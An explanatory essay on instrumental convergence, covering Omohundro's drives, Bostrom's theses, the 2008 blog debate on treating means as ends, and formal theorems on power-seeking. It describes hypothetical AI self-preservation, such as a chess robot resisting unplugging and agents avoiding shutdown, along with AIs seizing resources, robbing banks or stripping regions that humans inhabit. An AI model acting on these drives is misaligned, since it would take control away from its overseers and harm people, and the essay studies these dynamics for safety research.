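# Do Universal Instrumental Values Conflict with Human Values?

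## What universal instrumental values are and how the dispute began

Universal instrumental values are things, such as survival, resources, knowledge and better tools, that help an agent achieve almost any aim. The phrase dates from online discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) in 2008, and the idea has since become a standard argument about how advanced AI might behave. A human civilisation that put everything into survival and growth would presumably outlast one that also spent energy on music, friendship and care for the old, but people dispute whether it would still have anything worth surviving for.

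Philosophers distinguish final values (often called "terminal values"), which a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental values, which she wants because they help her get something else. If a woman saves money to visit her sister overseas, time with her sister is the final value, and the savings and the plane ticket are instrumental. If she then decides to open a bakery or give to her church instead, the ticket is useless to her, but her savings are as useful as before, and so are her health, her free time and her ability to do sums. Universal instrumental values are the ones that stay useful through nearly any change of purpose.

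Means can also turn into ends. A miser starts by saving for something and ends up valuing the money for itself. Evolution had a similar effect on the whole species. Because sex produced children, natural selection favoured ancestors who had it, and their descendants enjoy it for itself, even when they use contraception. The essay *In Praise of Boredom* treats this as the general pattern behind human emotions, in which behaviour that once served to spread genes became something people pursue for its own sake. Human final values therefore already include some things that began as means, most obviously survival.

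### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would share certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. A goal-seeking system would model its own workings and improve itself. It would express its goals as an explicit utility function, a rule that scores every outcome by how well it meets those goals, and would try to act as a rational economic agent. It would also guard that function against tampering, protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

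*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) later restated the drives using the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so plans in which it stays plugged in score higher, and a robot that picks the highest-scoring plan will resist anyone who tries to unplug it. It will also seek computing power, which improves its play, and money, which buys chess books and tutors. If nothing in its goal counts against it, the robot will break into computers or rob banks to get them. Improving its search algorithm takes effort once and helps for as long as the robot runs. It will resist being given checkers as a second goal, because it would then play less chess. An article in Scientific American makes the point about survival with a robot sent out for coffee, which has a reason to disable its own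 off switch because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

The robot's reasoning requires only a goal and a calculation of expected success, not a fear of death or a love of money. The same calculation also limits each drive. Under what Omohundro calls the resource balance principle, a rational system divides its resources so that one more unit would add the same amount to expected success wherever it went. By the same principle, a civilisation with human final values would devote resources to defence only up to the point where another unit would do more good if devoted to music.

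Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the idea its usual academic form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defended two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on a beach. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that such a machine would still have predictable intermediate goals, because certain things raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom named five of these goals and gave reasons to expect them as well as reasons for exceptions.

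| Instrumental value | Why it helps with most goals | Where the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can still work for its goal | The goal does not reach into the future, or a copy would do the job as well |
| Goal preservation | An agent will serve its present goals later only if it still has them | Others reward a change of goals, the agent wants to become a different kind of agent, or the goal is costly to store |
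| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning makes for better decisions | Reliable expert advice is at hand, or learning costs more than it returns |
| Better technology | The same inputs yield more of what the agent wants | Development costs too much, or the agent's own values forbid the technology |
| Resource acquisition | With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal | Acquisition is expensive, or rivals already hold what there is |

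Even agents with modest wants may have reason to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom argues that an agent concerned only with its home planet would still have reason to harvest distant galaxies, since it could use the surplus to build stronger defences and compute better ways of running the planet. Once self-copying probes exist, it would need little more than one successful launch. He is more hesitant about agents with rivals of similar power, because strategy then complicates their reasons for acquiring resources in ways that, he writes, nobody fully understands. Much of the later dispute is about this case.

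Goal preservation, which means keeping one's final values unchanged over time, is the awkward item on the list. Bostrom calls it in a sense more fundamental than survival. A software agent can copy itself or move to another body, so losing one body need not matter much to it, but losing its goals would leave nobody working for them. If he is right, an agent that pursues the whole list keeps its final values, and a civilisation that abandoned human values in order to survive would be violating one universal instrumental value to serve another. Yet the idea that final values might be a burden also appeared early on, in Bostrom's exception for values that take many resources to store and are unlikely ever to affect a decision. An agent has an instrumental reason to delete those values.

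The two authors differ over wording, which matters a little. Bostrom dislikes "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people have no drive to file tax returns even though filing them serves many human goals. He also claims less than "universal" implies, since his thesis covers a wide range of goals and situations but allows for exceptions. Writers still dispute individual values on the list. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, rejects self-improvement. He adds that talk of an AI's reasons, fears and goals can be metaphorical throughout, because the arguments require only that the system act as if it had them.

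### Where the phrase came from

A blogger writing as Roko introduced the phrase "universal instrumental values", which neither list used, in posts from 2008. He went further than Omohundro by suggesting that if agents with very different aims all end up pursuing the same means, then perhaps those means have some claim to be called right, and one might adopt them as ends.

A reader of Roko's blog objected that an agent that wants to maximise pleasure and an agent that wants to maximise suffering both have use for power, but each wants it for itself and its allies. The first would rather see total power in the world shrink than see the second get most of it. Roko conceded that he had been ambiguous and said he had meant that each agent, considered on its own, would arrive at the same notion of the right thing to do. That is a much weaker sort of agreement, because agents who agree in this sense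 can still fight each other for power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published a longer reply that directly attacked the idea of turning means into ends. Roko said that he would not want anyone to build such untested philosophy into the goals of a powerful AI, and that he was interested in giving transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, a more formal basis.

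Richard Hollerith had been working on a similar idea for longer, under the name "Goal System Zero". It has two parts. The first is to make the process that carries out goals more secure and robust, which would probably mean sending machines out from Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light and building vast computing capacity. The second is to refine that process's model of reality, chiefly through physics and cosmology. The name includes "Zero" because the system doesn't specify a goal for the process to carry out.

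Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on these blogs, contributed the phrase "God's utility function". He took it from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who had asked what a divine engineer would have been trying to maximise in designing living things. Dawkins's answer, in *God's Utility Function*, is the survival of DNA. Tyler, in a video essay with the same title, prefers entropy production. On this view, living things seek out sources of order, such as sunlight or food, use them to power growth and reproduction, and leave heat and waste behind; the descendants of the organisms that did so first and best fill modern ecosystems.

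In the comments under Yudkowsky's reply to Roko, Tyler remarked that Roko's values, Omohundro's drives, Goal System Zero and God's utility function were all one idea. They are similar, since in each case a process that expands and consumes resources appears whatever the starting point, but they are not the same. Omohundro describes what a reasoning agent would choose as a means to its goal, whereas living systems produce entropy whether or not they choose anything, and a forest does so as well as a robot. Tyler also left out that Roko treated the means as ends, which was what people argued about.

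### The argument under "Value Is Fragile"

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Value is Fragile*, published on 29 January 2009. He argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morality reliably and in detail. If those goals omit a single important value, such as the dislike of endless repetition, the future may be dull or empty even if every other value survives.

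In the comments below it, one participant took the opposite side and described a trade-off. Deviating further from universal instrumental values raises a civilisation's chance of dying out through accident or at the hands of aliens, while adhering to them more closely makes it lose more of its own values. This commenter thought the loss would be modest, because natural selection had shaped human values to be fairly close to the universal ones. The position depends almost entirely on the size of this overlap, which is the share of what humans value that would still come about if survival, resources and growth became the only ends. If the overlap is high, people would give up a few things they care about and protect the rest.

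An opponent replied that people want to avoid extinction because it would end their pursuit of everything else they care about, and that survival without those things would be pointless. The opponent thought it sensible to balance survival against other values, as individuals already do. Someone who drives to see friends, for example, accepts a small risk of death for the sake of a life worth having. The opponent suggested that the two of them might disagree only over what percentage of resources should go to survival and what percentage to other values.

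Another proposal was a compromise called the late switch. A civilisation would expand first, just as any other ambitious agent would, and turn to its final values only when the expansion was over and no rival remained. The first commenter raised two doubts about it. The civilisation may never be sure that no stronger opponent is waiting. It would also have to preserve its final values for billions of years, and an agent gives up some growth or safety by keeping final values other than its own expansion. The commenter judged that loss to be small but still intolerable, because it would be a handicap against possible rivals.

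### Means, ends and selection

Much of the confusion in these exchanges comes from running together three different things that might happen.

A civilisation can adopt universal instrumental values as means, pursuing survival and resources to serve the final values it already has, as the woman with the savings account does. Nobody in the dispute objects to this in principle. The disagreements are practical ones about how much to devote to these pursuits and when to stop, and the late switch is one extreme answer.

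A civilisation that instead adopts them as ends replaces its final values with survival, resources and growth. It becomes a pure expander, an agent that values only its own growth. One commenter was reminded of O'Brien in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, who tells his prisoner that power is an end and not a means. From outside, a pure expander and a civilisation that plans a late switch might look identical for a very long time. They would behave differently only when the expansion ends, if it ever does, because the expander has nothing to switch to.

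Selection can also push a population towards these values even if nobody chooses them. Suppose a thousand groups leave to settle other stars, and those that spend the most on expansion found the most daughter settlements. After enough generations, most settlements will descend from the heavy spenders, even if every founder meant to keep human values and most of them succeeded. Arguments about what is worth wanting cannot affect this process. One participant in these discussions was content with it, reasoning that evolution produced whatever is valuable now and will produce whatever is valuable later.

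Answering one of these questions does little to settle the others. Even if someone is convinced that power is worthless in itself, those who disagree could still end up in control of everything. And proof that selection favours pure expanders would not give anyone a reason to admire them.

### A break-even rule

The commenters traded judgements such as "fairly small" and "heavily overlapping" and never multiplied them out. A simple rule does so; it is a calculation made here, and none of the writers above proposed it. Count extinction as 0 and a future with human values intact as 1. Let *k* be the chance of survival if a civilisation keeps its final values, *d* the chance if it drops them and adopts the means as ends, and *v* the overlap. Keeping the values then has an expected worth of *k* × 1, and dropping them an expected worth of *d* × *v*. Dropping them is better only if

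*v* > *k* / *d*.

If keeping human values lowers the chance of survival from 0.90 to 0.89, exchanging them for universal instrumental values is worthwhile only if the two overlap by more than 0.89 / 0.90, or about 98.9%. A civilisation should refuse that exchange if it would lose even 2% of what it cares about. If keeping human values halves the chance, from 0.90 to 0.45, an overlap above 50% is enough. The threshold depends on the ratio of the two chances. If they are 0.01 and 0.02, the difference is again one percentage point, but the threshold is 50%. The first commenter's claims that keeping human values barely reduces the chance of survival and that they are a luxury are therefore consistent only if overlap is nearly complete or the chance of survival is already very low.

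The rule rests on several assumptions, some of which favour one side. It measures the future by present human values, which will not satisfy anyone who sees the universal ones as "nature's values", as the first commenter suggested one might. It values a small chance of a great good at its expected value, with no extra caution about extinction. It also allows only two options. If a late switch were a third option and worked perfectly, it would combine the higher chance of survival with the full worth of 1, and no overlap short of 100% could justify adopting the means as ends. The case for adopting them therefore requires either a real disadvantage to keeping human values until the switch or a real danger that the switch never comes.

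It also assumes that nothing is worse than extinction, and this is the assumption that causes the most serious problem if it is false. The opponent in the comments offered a choice between the death of the human race and its eternal survival under torture by a sadistic AI, and thought that any sane person would choose death. In such a case the future has negative value, so overlap is no longer a share between 0 and 1, and raising the chance of reaching that future makes matters worse.

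Bad futures can also count in favour of the other side. Suppose that a civilisation that loses to its rivals lives on in misery instead of dying out, and that this outcome is valued at −10 instead of 0. If the survival chances of 0.89 and 0.90 are now treated as chances of escaping defeat, the required overlap falls from 98.9% to about 87.8%, because the extra percentage point of safety prevents something far worse than extinction.

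## Philosophical argument: should useful means become ends?

Under the break-even rule, a civilisation that drops its human values pays a price and gets some safety in return. Roko's argument of 2008 did not depend on a bargain of this kind. He thought that the universal instrumental values had a better claim to be final values than the things people happen to care about, because that claim did not rest on being human. He called the work unfinished and never laid it out step by step, but it comes to something like this:

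1. Agents with very different final values will nearly all pursue the same means.
2. Whether nearly all agents pursue something is a question with one answer, whoever asks it.
3. A list of human goods has no such standing, since a different kind of mind would write a different list.
4. An agent should prefer final values that nearly every agent has reason to pursue over values peculiar to its own kind.
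5. So it should take the universal instrumental values as its final values, and take no others.

Premise 3 was directed at a list of goods by the philosopher William Frankena, which Roko had quoted. The list includes life, consciousness, activity, health, pleasure, happiness and knowledge, and Roko thought his own values were more objective than these. Without Premise 4, which is about what anyone ought to want, Premises 1 and 2 only describe how other agents behave.

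### Hollerith's version

Hollerith reached a similar position with Goal System Zero, which keeps the secure process and the better model of reality but leaves out the goal. One reason to want something like this, according to a sympathetic commenter, is that human goals tend to go wrong when people follow them to the limit. If the goal is happiness, for example, people ought to wire their brains for permanent bliss, but most sane people would refuse.

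Hollerith tried to live by the idea. In remarks collected as *All of rhollerith's Comments + Replies*, he says that he is indifferent to impermanent effects, which for him include all inner experience, his own and everyone else's. In *off topic thread may 2009* (2009), another participant, Richard Kennaway, had posed a choice between having a torturer rip off one fingernail and enduring 24 hours of unimaginable pain, after which neuroscientists would erase the memory and repair every after-effect. Hollerith chose the 24 hours without hesitation, explaining that there is no counter somewhere that goes up with each good experience and down with each bad one. He would even choose the 24 hours over a speck of dust in his eye, because the speck might damage his sight.

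One participant objected that the universe will probably run down, so a view on which nothing temporary matters gives everything a value of zero. Hollerith largely agreed about the physics. He hoped that some other region of reality might last and that someone might influence it, but said that if there were no such region, he had no preference about what happened. Kennaway asked whether, in that case, he would mind going back to the torturers. Hollerith answered that he would try to get himself released, and after further questions from Anna Salamon, he withdrew the claim that he would have no preferences. So he had an ordinary dislike of pain all along, and he fell back on it when Goal System Zero gave no guidance.

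When asked why only permanent effects should count, Hollerith wrote that a system of values is a definition and that he was loyal to this one. He did not claim to have discovered a fact about the world, which makes his position more modest than Roko's premise 4 and harder to refute.

### Judging values by other values

In *Invisible Frameworks*, his reply to Roko published on 22 August 2008, Yudkowsky begins by challenging the word "universal". For any action Roko names, one can describe a possible mind whose only rule is to refuse it. Roko can respond by claiming only that "nearly all" minds would take the action. Yudkowsky grants that once someone settles how much weight to give each possible mind, a large majority would probably accept some offers, such as free energy. But the size of that majority depends on the weights and on how one sorts actions into kinds, so Premise 2 is true only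 after someone has made those choices.

Travel is useful for nearly any purpose, so driving a car seems to qualify as a universal means, but an agent that adopted it as an end would drive around with no destination. Roko's examples were things like creativity. Yudkowsky suspected that Roko had felt some discomfort about the car and none about creativity, and had chosen the list by human taste before counting how many agents would find each item useful.

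His main objection is to premise 4. He had earlier invented the Pebblesorters, creatures who care only whether a heap of pebbles contains a prime number. A Pebblesorter who learns that 91 is 7 times 13 will see that a heap of 91 is bad. The arithmetic is objective, but no human would change her life because of it. Once the weights and categories are fixed, the number of agents who pursue a certain means is also objective, but so is the amount of health in a region. The first fact moves Roko, the second moves most people, and neither would move an AI that wants only paperclips. Anyone who changes her values because of an argument already has some standard by which it counts, and that standard is her own rather than one supplied by the universe.

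Roko resisted at first. He took Yudkowsky to be saying that a moral theory is objective only if every possible computer program would agree with it. No theory could pass that test, since it is easy to write a program that answers "I disagree" to everything, and Roko thought some other test, rooted in reality, must pick out certain values as special. After thinking about it for a long time, he conceded that finding universality attractive is itself a preference, which one can reject like any other. He still considered the exercise useful because it spelled out a common theme in transhumanist thought, which he called "techno-worship".

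Meanwhile, another commenter had tried to save the appeal to consensus by no longer mentioning means. The commenter proposed that an action is moral if most of the agents who accept this definition consider it moral. Such agents could not agree to disagree, but the commenter admitted that they could still settle on torture.

The objection to premise 4 therefore succeeds, and the man who proposed the argument accepted it. But it doesn't prove that human values are correct. Yudkowsky acknowledges that he also judges from within a standard, and argues that no one can judge from outside one. If someone reflects carefully and finds that she cares about growth for its own sake above everything else, as Hollerith cared about permanence, this reasoning can't show that she is mistaken, only that she can't justify her preference by appealing to the nature of the universe.

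A sensible agent may still sometimes have reason to turn a means into an end. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an advanced AI might alter its own utility function in order to cooperate, bargain, promise and threaten more effectively. Other agents would have to be able to observe at least part of the function. If they can see that an AI now values keeping its word for its own sake, they may offer it deals that they would refuse to an AI that keeps its word only when doing so serves its other goals. The AI's earlier values then give it good reason to make a means into an end, despite the usual case for goal preservation. A civilisation might make survival and growth ends in themselves on the same grounds, if it expected this to lead to a better future as judged by its present values. It would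 need to know how much of what it cares about would remain and how much danger it would avoid. The number of other agents who want survival and growth would be irrelevant.

### Power for whom?

Carl Shulman, a reader of Roko's blog who writes about the long-run future of AI, contrasted an agent that maximises pleasure with one that maximises suffering. His objection to premise 1 is more damaging than it looks.

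In *[SEQ RERUN] Invisible Frameworks*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, a commenter makes nearly the same point with a button that gives the commenter's future self free energy. The commenter wants people to be happy and would press it. Someone who wanted people to be unhappy would not press the same button, because the energy would go to the commenter, who wants the opposite. Another participant answers with an example in which an agent sets switch A now and whoever is in charge later sets switch B. The numbers can be read as total happiness.

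| | B left alone | B flipped |
|---|---|---|
| **A left alone** | +1 | −1 |
| **A flipped** | +3 | −3 |

Flipping A triples what the holder of B can do, for good or ill, so A stands for capability. A happiness maximiser who will also control B flips only A and gets +3. A happiness minimiser who will also control B flips both and gets −3. Both flip A, which is the agreement Roko noticed. But in any actual situation, a particular agent will control B, and the maximiser and minimiser then want different things done with A. If the maximiser will control B, a minimiser who controls A leaves it alone to keep happiness at +1 instead of +3. If the minimiser will control B, a maximiser who controls A also leaves it alone, accepting −1 to avoid −3.

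Roko answered that he had meant each agent considered in isolation. This fairly describes the case where every agent imagines itself at B, and in that case the agents do converge. But his argument has to end in a final value, and he must specify what is being valued. If it is capability in general, no matter who holds it, premise 1 gives it no support, because hardly any agent wanted that even as a means. If it is the agent's own capability, premise 1 does support it, but each agent then has a different final value, so agents who each want to be the most powerful do not share a morality. It is hard to see a third reading that would help him, and Shulman's objection seems decisive against the argument as Roko first gave it.

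Hollerith's position is slightly stronger, because two agents can both improve their models of physics without either losing. Even so, the pleasure maximiser has no reason to welcome progress in physics by an enemy who will use it to make weapons.

Roko did not want anyone to use his idea to set the goals of a powerful AI. He favoured encoding values that people already have, perhaps through coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's scheme for working out what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. He believed his own philosophy might matter if technology transformed the world slowly, without a sudden leap in AI. This caution about new ideas is sensible, but it is in some tension with his conclusion, because anyone who was sure that the universal values were the right ones would presumably want the most powerful agent on Earth to have them.

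### Destroying all other agents

If agents compete for the same resources, eliminating every agent with different aims would seem to help with almost any goal. One commenter proposed this as a universal instrumental value that nobody would call right, and guessed that Roko had never considered it because he was looking only for means that people find appealing. Another commenter thought Roko might well endorse it.

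The reply was that destroying everyone else looks useful only to people who ignore the resources it takes. Animals seldom wage war on the rest of their own species, since they usually have more productive things to do. This is a reasonable explanation of why most agents leave most others alone. An attack that uses 40 units of resources to remove a rival who would have taken 10 leaves the attacker 30 units worse off.

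But whether destroying a rival is worthwhile depends on the resources it takes. If better weapons reduce these from 40 units to 2, the same rival becomes worth destroying, and an agent that has adopted the means as ends has no other reason not to do it. A person with ordinary human values who could easily kill her competitors has a further reason not to, which is that she would be killing them. Anyone who relies on this reply therefore still has to show that destruction will continue to take many resources, even for an agent much stronger than its neighbours, for whom one would expect it to take few.

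### Means with nothing at the end

The oldest objection to treating means as ends is that people who do it never reach their ends. Yudkowsky's aimless driver illustrates this mistake, which he calls both losing one's purpose and counting the same value twice. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* makes the double counting easier to see by describing a decision system in which the two kinds of value are separate types, like integers and floating-point numbers in a programming language that never converts between them automatically. In such a system, the value of driving to a party is only the probability of getting there multiplied by the value of the party.

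Suppose a woman values attending a dinner party at 10 points. She has a 90% chance of getting there if she drives and a 50% chance if she walks, so driving is worth 9 and walking 5. Because driving is worth 4 points more, she decides to value it for its own sake at 4. Next week's party is next door. She is certain to arrive on foot, so walking is worth 10. If she drives, there is still a 10% chance that a breakdown or lack of parking will stop her, so the party is worth 9, but the 4 points for driving bring the total to 13, and she takes the car. She will miss some parties she could have attended because she counts the car's usefulness twice. In this example she still values parties as well as driving. Roko concluded that agents should get *all* their final values from the universal means, in which case she would no longer value parties for their own sake.

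A commenter in a related thread applied the argument to the whole future. If someone values A, B and C for their own sake and has to do D, E and F to get them, it makes sense to start with D, E and F. But a future filled with D, E and F that almost never contains A, B or C is of no use to her. She would have become one more replicator fighting for resources. The commenter thought she would do better to sit still and hope someone less single-minded brought about A, B and C by luck.

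This argument against adopting the means as ends works whenever the ends are separate from the means, but it doesn't work against a long period of preparation. Waiting for luck is better than preparing endlessly, but not better than preparing and eventually stopping, and the late switch is a plan to stop. The defender of universal instrumental values in that thread fully accepted the point about D, E and F but denied that it described the human situation, again because of the overlap. If the overlap is high, the preparations would include much of A, B and C. How high it is depends on what humans actually value, which no general argument about means and ends can settle.

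A later commenter read Roko more charitably, suggesting he might have been reaching for the idea that people enjoy using their abilities, and that a life in which every wish came true instantly and without effort would lack something. That seems true of most people. Someone who likes carpentry wants to make the bench as well as have it. On this reading, a few means should count as ends because people enjoy them, but premise 4 was meant to work without that reason. They should also count only up to a point, since, as another commenter observed, driving is worth doing for its own sake until it gets boring.

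### Deep Blue and its 8,000 terms

The most interesting argument for giving up human values is one that the same school of commenters made under *Value is Fragile*, using an analogy with Deep Blue. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, looked ahead through possible moves and scored the resulting positions with a function of about 8,000 terms. A term might give credit for a safe king or a well-placed rook, and the machine chose moves that led to high totals.

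According to the argument, those 8,000 terms hold a great deal of information, but it can be replaced. If it were all lost, someone who knew only that the machine is supposed to win at chess could build another function that gets the same result, though the details might differ. Insisting on the original terms while improving everything else would severely limit the machine, because some of them are rough guesses that a better player would correct. Human values, on this view, play the same role for natural selection as the terms do for the chess machine. Appetite, curiosity and affection were rough guides to survival and reproduction, so a civilisation that preserves each of them exactly is keeping the implementation details and losing sight of the target they served.

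An opponent asked what would happen if Deep Blue cared, and took joy in satisfying the 8,000 terms whether or not it won. Those terms would then be its real target, and losing them would be a disaster from its point of view, however many games its replacement won. An emotional Deep Blue would have no reason to share its programmers' desire for victories. People are in the same position, since they love their children and not the propagation of their genes.

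The defender had a good answer. If Deep Blue sticks to its 8,000 terms, it may lose to a player who understands chess better, and the lost positions will probably score very badly on those same terms, so it would fail by its own standard. Similarly, people who pursue constant ecstasy now could cause extinction, which would leave no ecstasy at all.

This answer shows that a machine has reason to adopt survival as a means, but not that it should adopt survival as an end. Suppose a chess computer's only goal is to keep a knight in the centre of the board, and it scores a point for each move the knight stays there. Bad play ends the game early and stops the points, so the computer has every reason to learn chess, defend its king and discard any rule of thumb that gets it checkmated. But it has no reason to value winning. Given a choice between mate in three and another forty moves with the knight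 in place, it will play on. The defender is right that such a machine must take survival seriously and get better at the game. To show that it should also adopt survival as an end, the defender needs the further claim that the machine should serve the purpose behind its design, and the opponent had already asked why it should. That claim is weaker still for human beings, because natural selection had no purpose in the sense that IBM's engineers did.

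Nick Land, a British philosopher, has tried to supply the missing step. In a passage quoted and discussed in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, he holds that Omohundro's drives are the only real purposes there are. "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value," he writes, where hypertrophy means overgrowth. Even if this history is correct, knowing where final values came from does not tell us what they are now. A taste for music may have begun as an aid to courtship, but a widower who plays the cello alone is not courting anyone. If anything, Land's history suggests that overgrown means turn into new ends that no longer serve the old purpose, which would explain why people want so much besides survival.

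A more recent defender of Land's position sides with intelligence and growth for a different reason, arguing that a universe of paperclips would be dead residue, whereas increasing intelligence, complexity and depth of understanding is the only process known to generate new value. Many people will find this attractive, and it is probably the best argument anyone has made for growth as an end. But it recommends growth for what growth produces, which makes growth a means again. It also relies on a preference for new and complex things over endless repetition, which humans have and a paperclip maximiser does not, so Yudkowsky's question about whose standard is being used arises again.

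### Survival under torture

The defender also said that extinction is a very bad outcome by the standards of both genes and minds. The opponent responded by posing a choice between extinction and eternal torture, and concluded from it that people do not value survival for its own sake.

Most people probably would choose death over torture, but Hollerith's answers about torture show that it is too strong to say any sane person would. If only permanent effects on reality matter, and inner experience does not, then a tortured humanity that leaves some lasting mark is better than no humanity. This view may seem monstrous, but the torture case will not persuade someone who holds it, because the case relies on the value of inner experience, which he has given up.

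The opponent's conclusion also goes further than the case allows. The case shows that survival doesn't outrank everything else, so it can't be the only final value, but it could still be one of several. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes a man who would give his sister penicillin to save her life, but would withhold it, and then go off and cry, if saving her would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. Her life is still a final value for him, but something larger outweighs it. Avoiding eternal torture could outweigh survival in the same way.

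A fairer test would replace the torture with no experience at all. Imagine that the human race lasts forever as frozen embryos that nobody will ever thaw, and that no one else is left to know they exist. Someone who thinks this is no better than extinction values survival only as a means. If she feels it would still be a little better, she places a small final value on survival and would have to ask how much music or friendship she would give up for it.

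The defender replied that nobody is likely to face so stark a choice. The torture case also doesn't refute the partial trade the defender proposed, because a person can prefer extinction to endless torment and still accept fewer concerts in return for a better defence against asteroids.

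## Theorems: how universal these means are, and whether keeping one's values is among them

Roko's first premise, that agents with very different final values pursue the same means, is a claim about how many agents do so, and a small case shows how one might check it. An agent at a fork can go left to outcome A, or right to a second fork where it can choose B or C. We don't know what the agent wants, so we treat the six possible rankings of A, B and C as equally likely. A ranks first in two of the six, and B or C in the other four, so two agents in three go right. If the right branch offered nine outcomes, nine agents in ten would take it.

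Several of the theorems are elaborate versions of that count. Even in the simple version, a third of agents go left, and those who go right agree only about the first fork, since half want B and half want C. The result also depends on how the outcomes are divided. Suppose A is a house that the agent can paint blue or green. If the blue house and the green house count as separate outcomes, each branch offers two and the majority disappears. Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint about Roko's word "universal".

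### Why an indifferent agent strips a region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, proved a version that doesn't involve counting goals. Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. An agent scores the final state of every region and adds up the scores. At each step it divides its resources, which include energy and technology, among the regions. More resources make more actions possible, and some actions produce new resources.

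Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, so that every state of it gets the same score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a course of action that returns all the resources it uses and yields some extra. Solar panels, for example, eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. If a cheap lunch in that region would let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal plan takes resources from the region. Taking those resources loses the agent nothing it cares about and improves the result elsewhere, so any plan that leaves the region alone is worse than some plan that doesn't.

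Mild concern for the region does not protect it either. Suppose the agent values the region's best state 5 points more than its worst, and could use the region's resources to gain 8 points elsewhere. Taking them gains the agent at least 3 points, even if that leaves the region in its worst state. If the two states differ by 10 points, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will interfere.

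These theorems prove only that the agent takes something. To show how much it might take, Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a toy model called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and leaves permanent disorder, or spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants 1s, but more in some regions than in others. In a region where it doesn't care about 1s, it burns every bit or all but one, as long as there are enough 0s elsewhere to spend the energy on. In a region where it does care, it turns bits into 1s or burns them, and leaves at most one 0. Inhabitants who wanted the pattern 0110 would not get it in either kind of region.

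Likewise, the agent trades peacefully with the inhabitants of a region only while trade brings in more than force would. The asteroid belt has more energy than the Earth, but that doesn't keep people safe, since the agent can take both. It would leave the Earth alone only if it found that stripping the planet used up more than it yielded, which seems unlikely given that a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day.

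Two features of the model matter for the dispute about human values. First, the agent scores only the final state of the universe, so the model in effect assumes that nothing is lost by putting off everything one values until the end, but people who want music in the meantime would lose something by waiting. Second, the agent's utility function never changes. It burns bits to get more 1s and never comes to value energy for its own sake, so the theorems describe agents that adopt these means only as means.

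### Shuffling the rewards

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) studied the question in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. Thorstad (2026) gives a simplified version of their argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In this version, an agent moves among a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. The power of a state is roughly the reward an agent starting there could collect, averaged over the many reward functions it might have.

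Turner and colleagues took an arbitrary guess about how likely each reward function is and shuffled the rewards among the states, so that their result would not depend on any one guess. If the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of those open from a second state, then at least as many shufflings give more power to the first state as to the second. Under similar conditions, moving to the first state also tends to be optimal.

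In one example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Shutdown leads only to more shutdown, but each room has several states to move between. If shutdown is worth 3 to the agent, the best state on the left 2 and the best on the right 1, the agent shuts itself down. If the 3 is swapped with a reward in one of the rooms, the agent goes to that room instead. Because the rooms have more states than the single shutdown state, more of these arrangements lead the agent into a room than to shutdown. Turner and colleagues concluded that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that far-sighted agents tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

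Others have since relaxed the assumption that the agent behaves optimally. According to *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the result to a broad class of decision-makers that someone could redirect from one objective to another, and Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argued that an agent that learns its goal in training is likely to avoid shutdown in new situations.

### Decision trees and random goals

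In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) thought that the earlier theorems assumed too much about the agent's goals or its surroundings. His agent faces a finite decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events in which each path ends in one of at least three outcomes. Any strategy gives each outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. The agent gives every outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and maximises its expected utility, so a position in the tree is worth as much to it as the best lottery available from there.

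To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random, under three conditions. The draw is symmetric, meaning that swapping the utilities of two outcomes produces an equally likely function. It is regular, meaning that it excludes no range of possible utilities. And there is no chance that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, since such an agent would have no goals. Tarsney does not assume that high utilities are as common as low ones, or that the utility of one outcome is independent of the utility of another. This partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint, because Tarsney's positive results hold for every weighting of goals that meets the conditions. But they still depend on someone's list of outcomes, and splitting one outcome into two changes which draws count as symmetric.

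Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence. A means is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option with more of it as the option with less. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the option with more, and absolutely convergent if the agent is certain to. He treats having more power as having a wider range of lotteries to choose from, and proves that the strength of convergence depends on what "wider" means.

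| How the larger range of lotteries relates to the smaller | Convergence on the larger range |
|---|---|
| It contains the whole smaller range and something more | Strict |
| It extends beyond the smaller range in every direction | Absolute |
| It contains a relabelled copy of the smaller range and something more | Weak |
| It extends in every direction beyond a relabelled copy of the smaller range | Strict |

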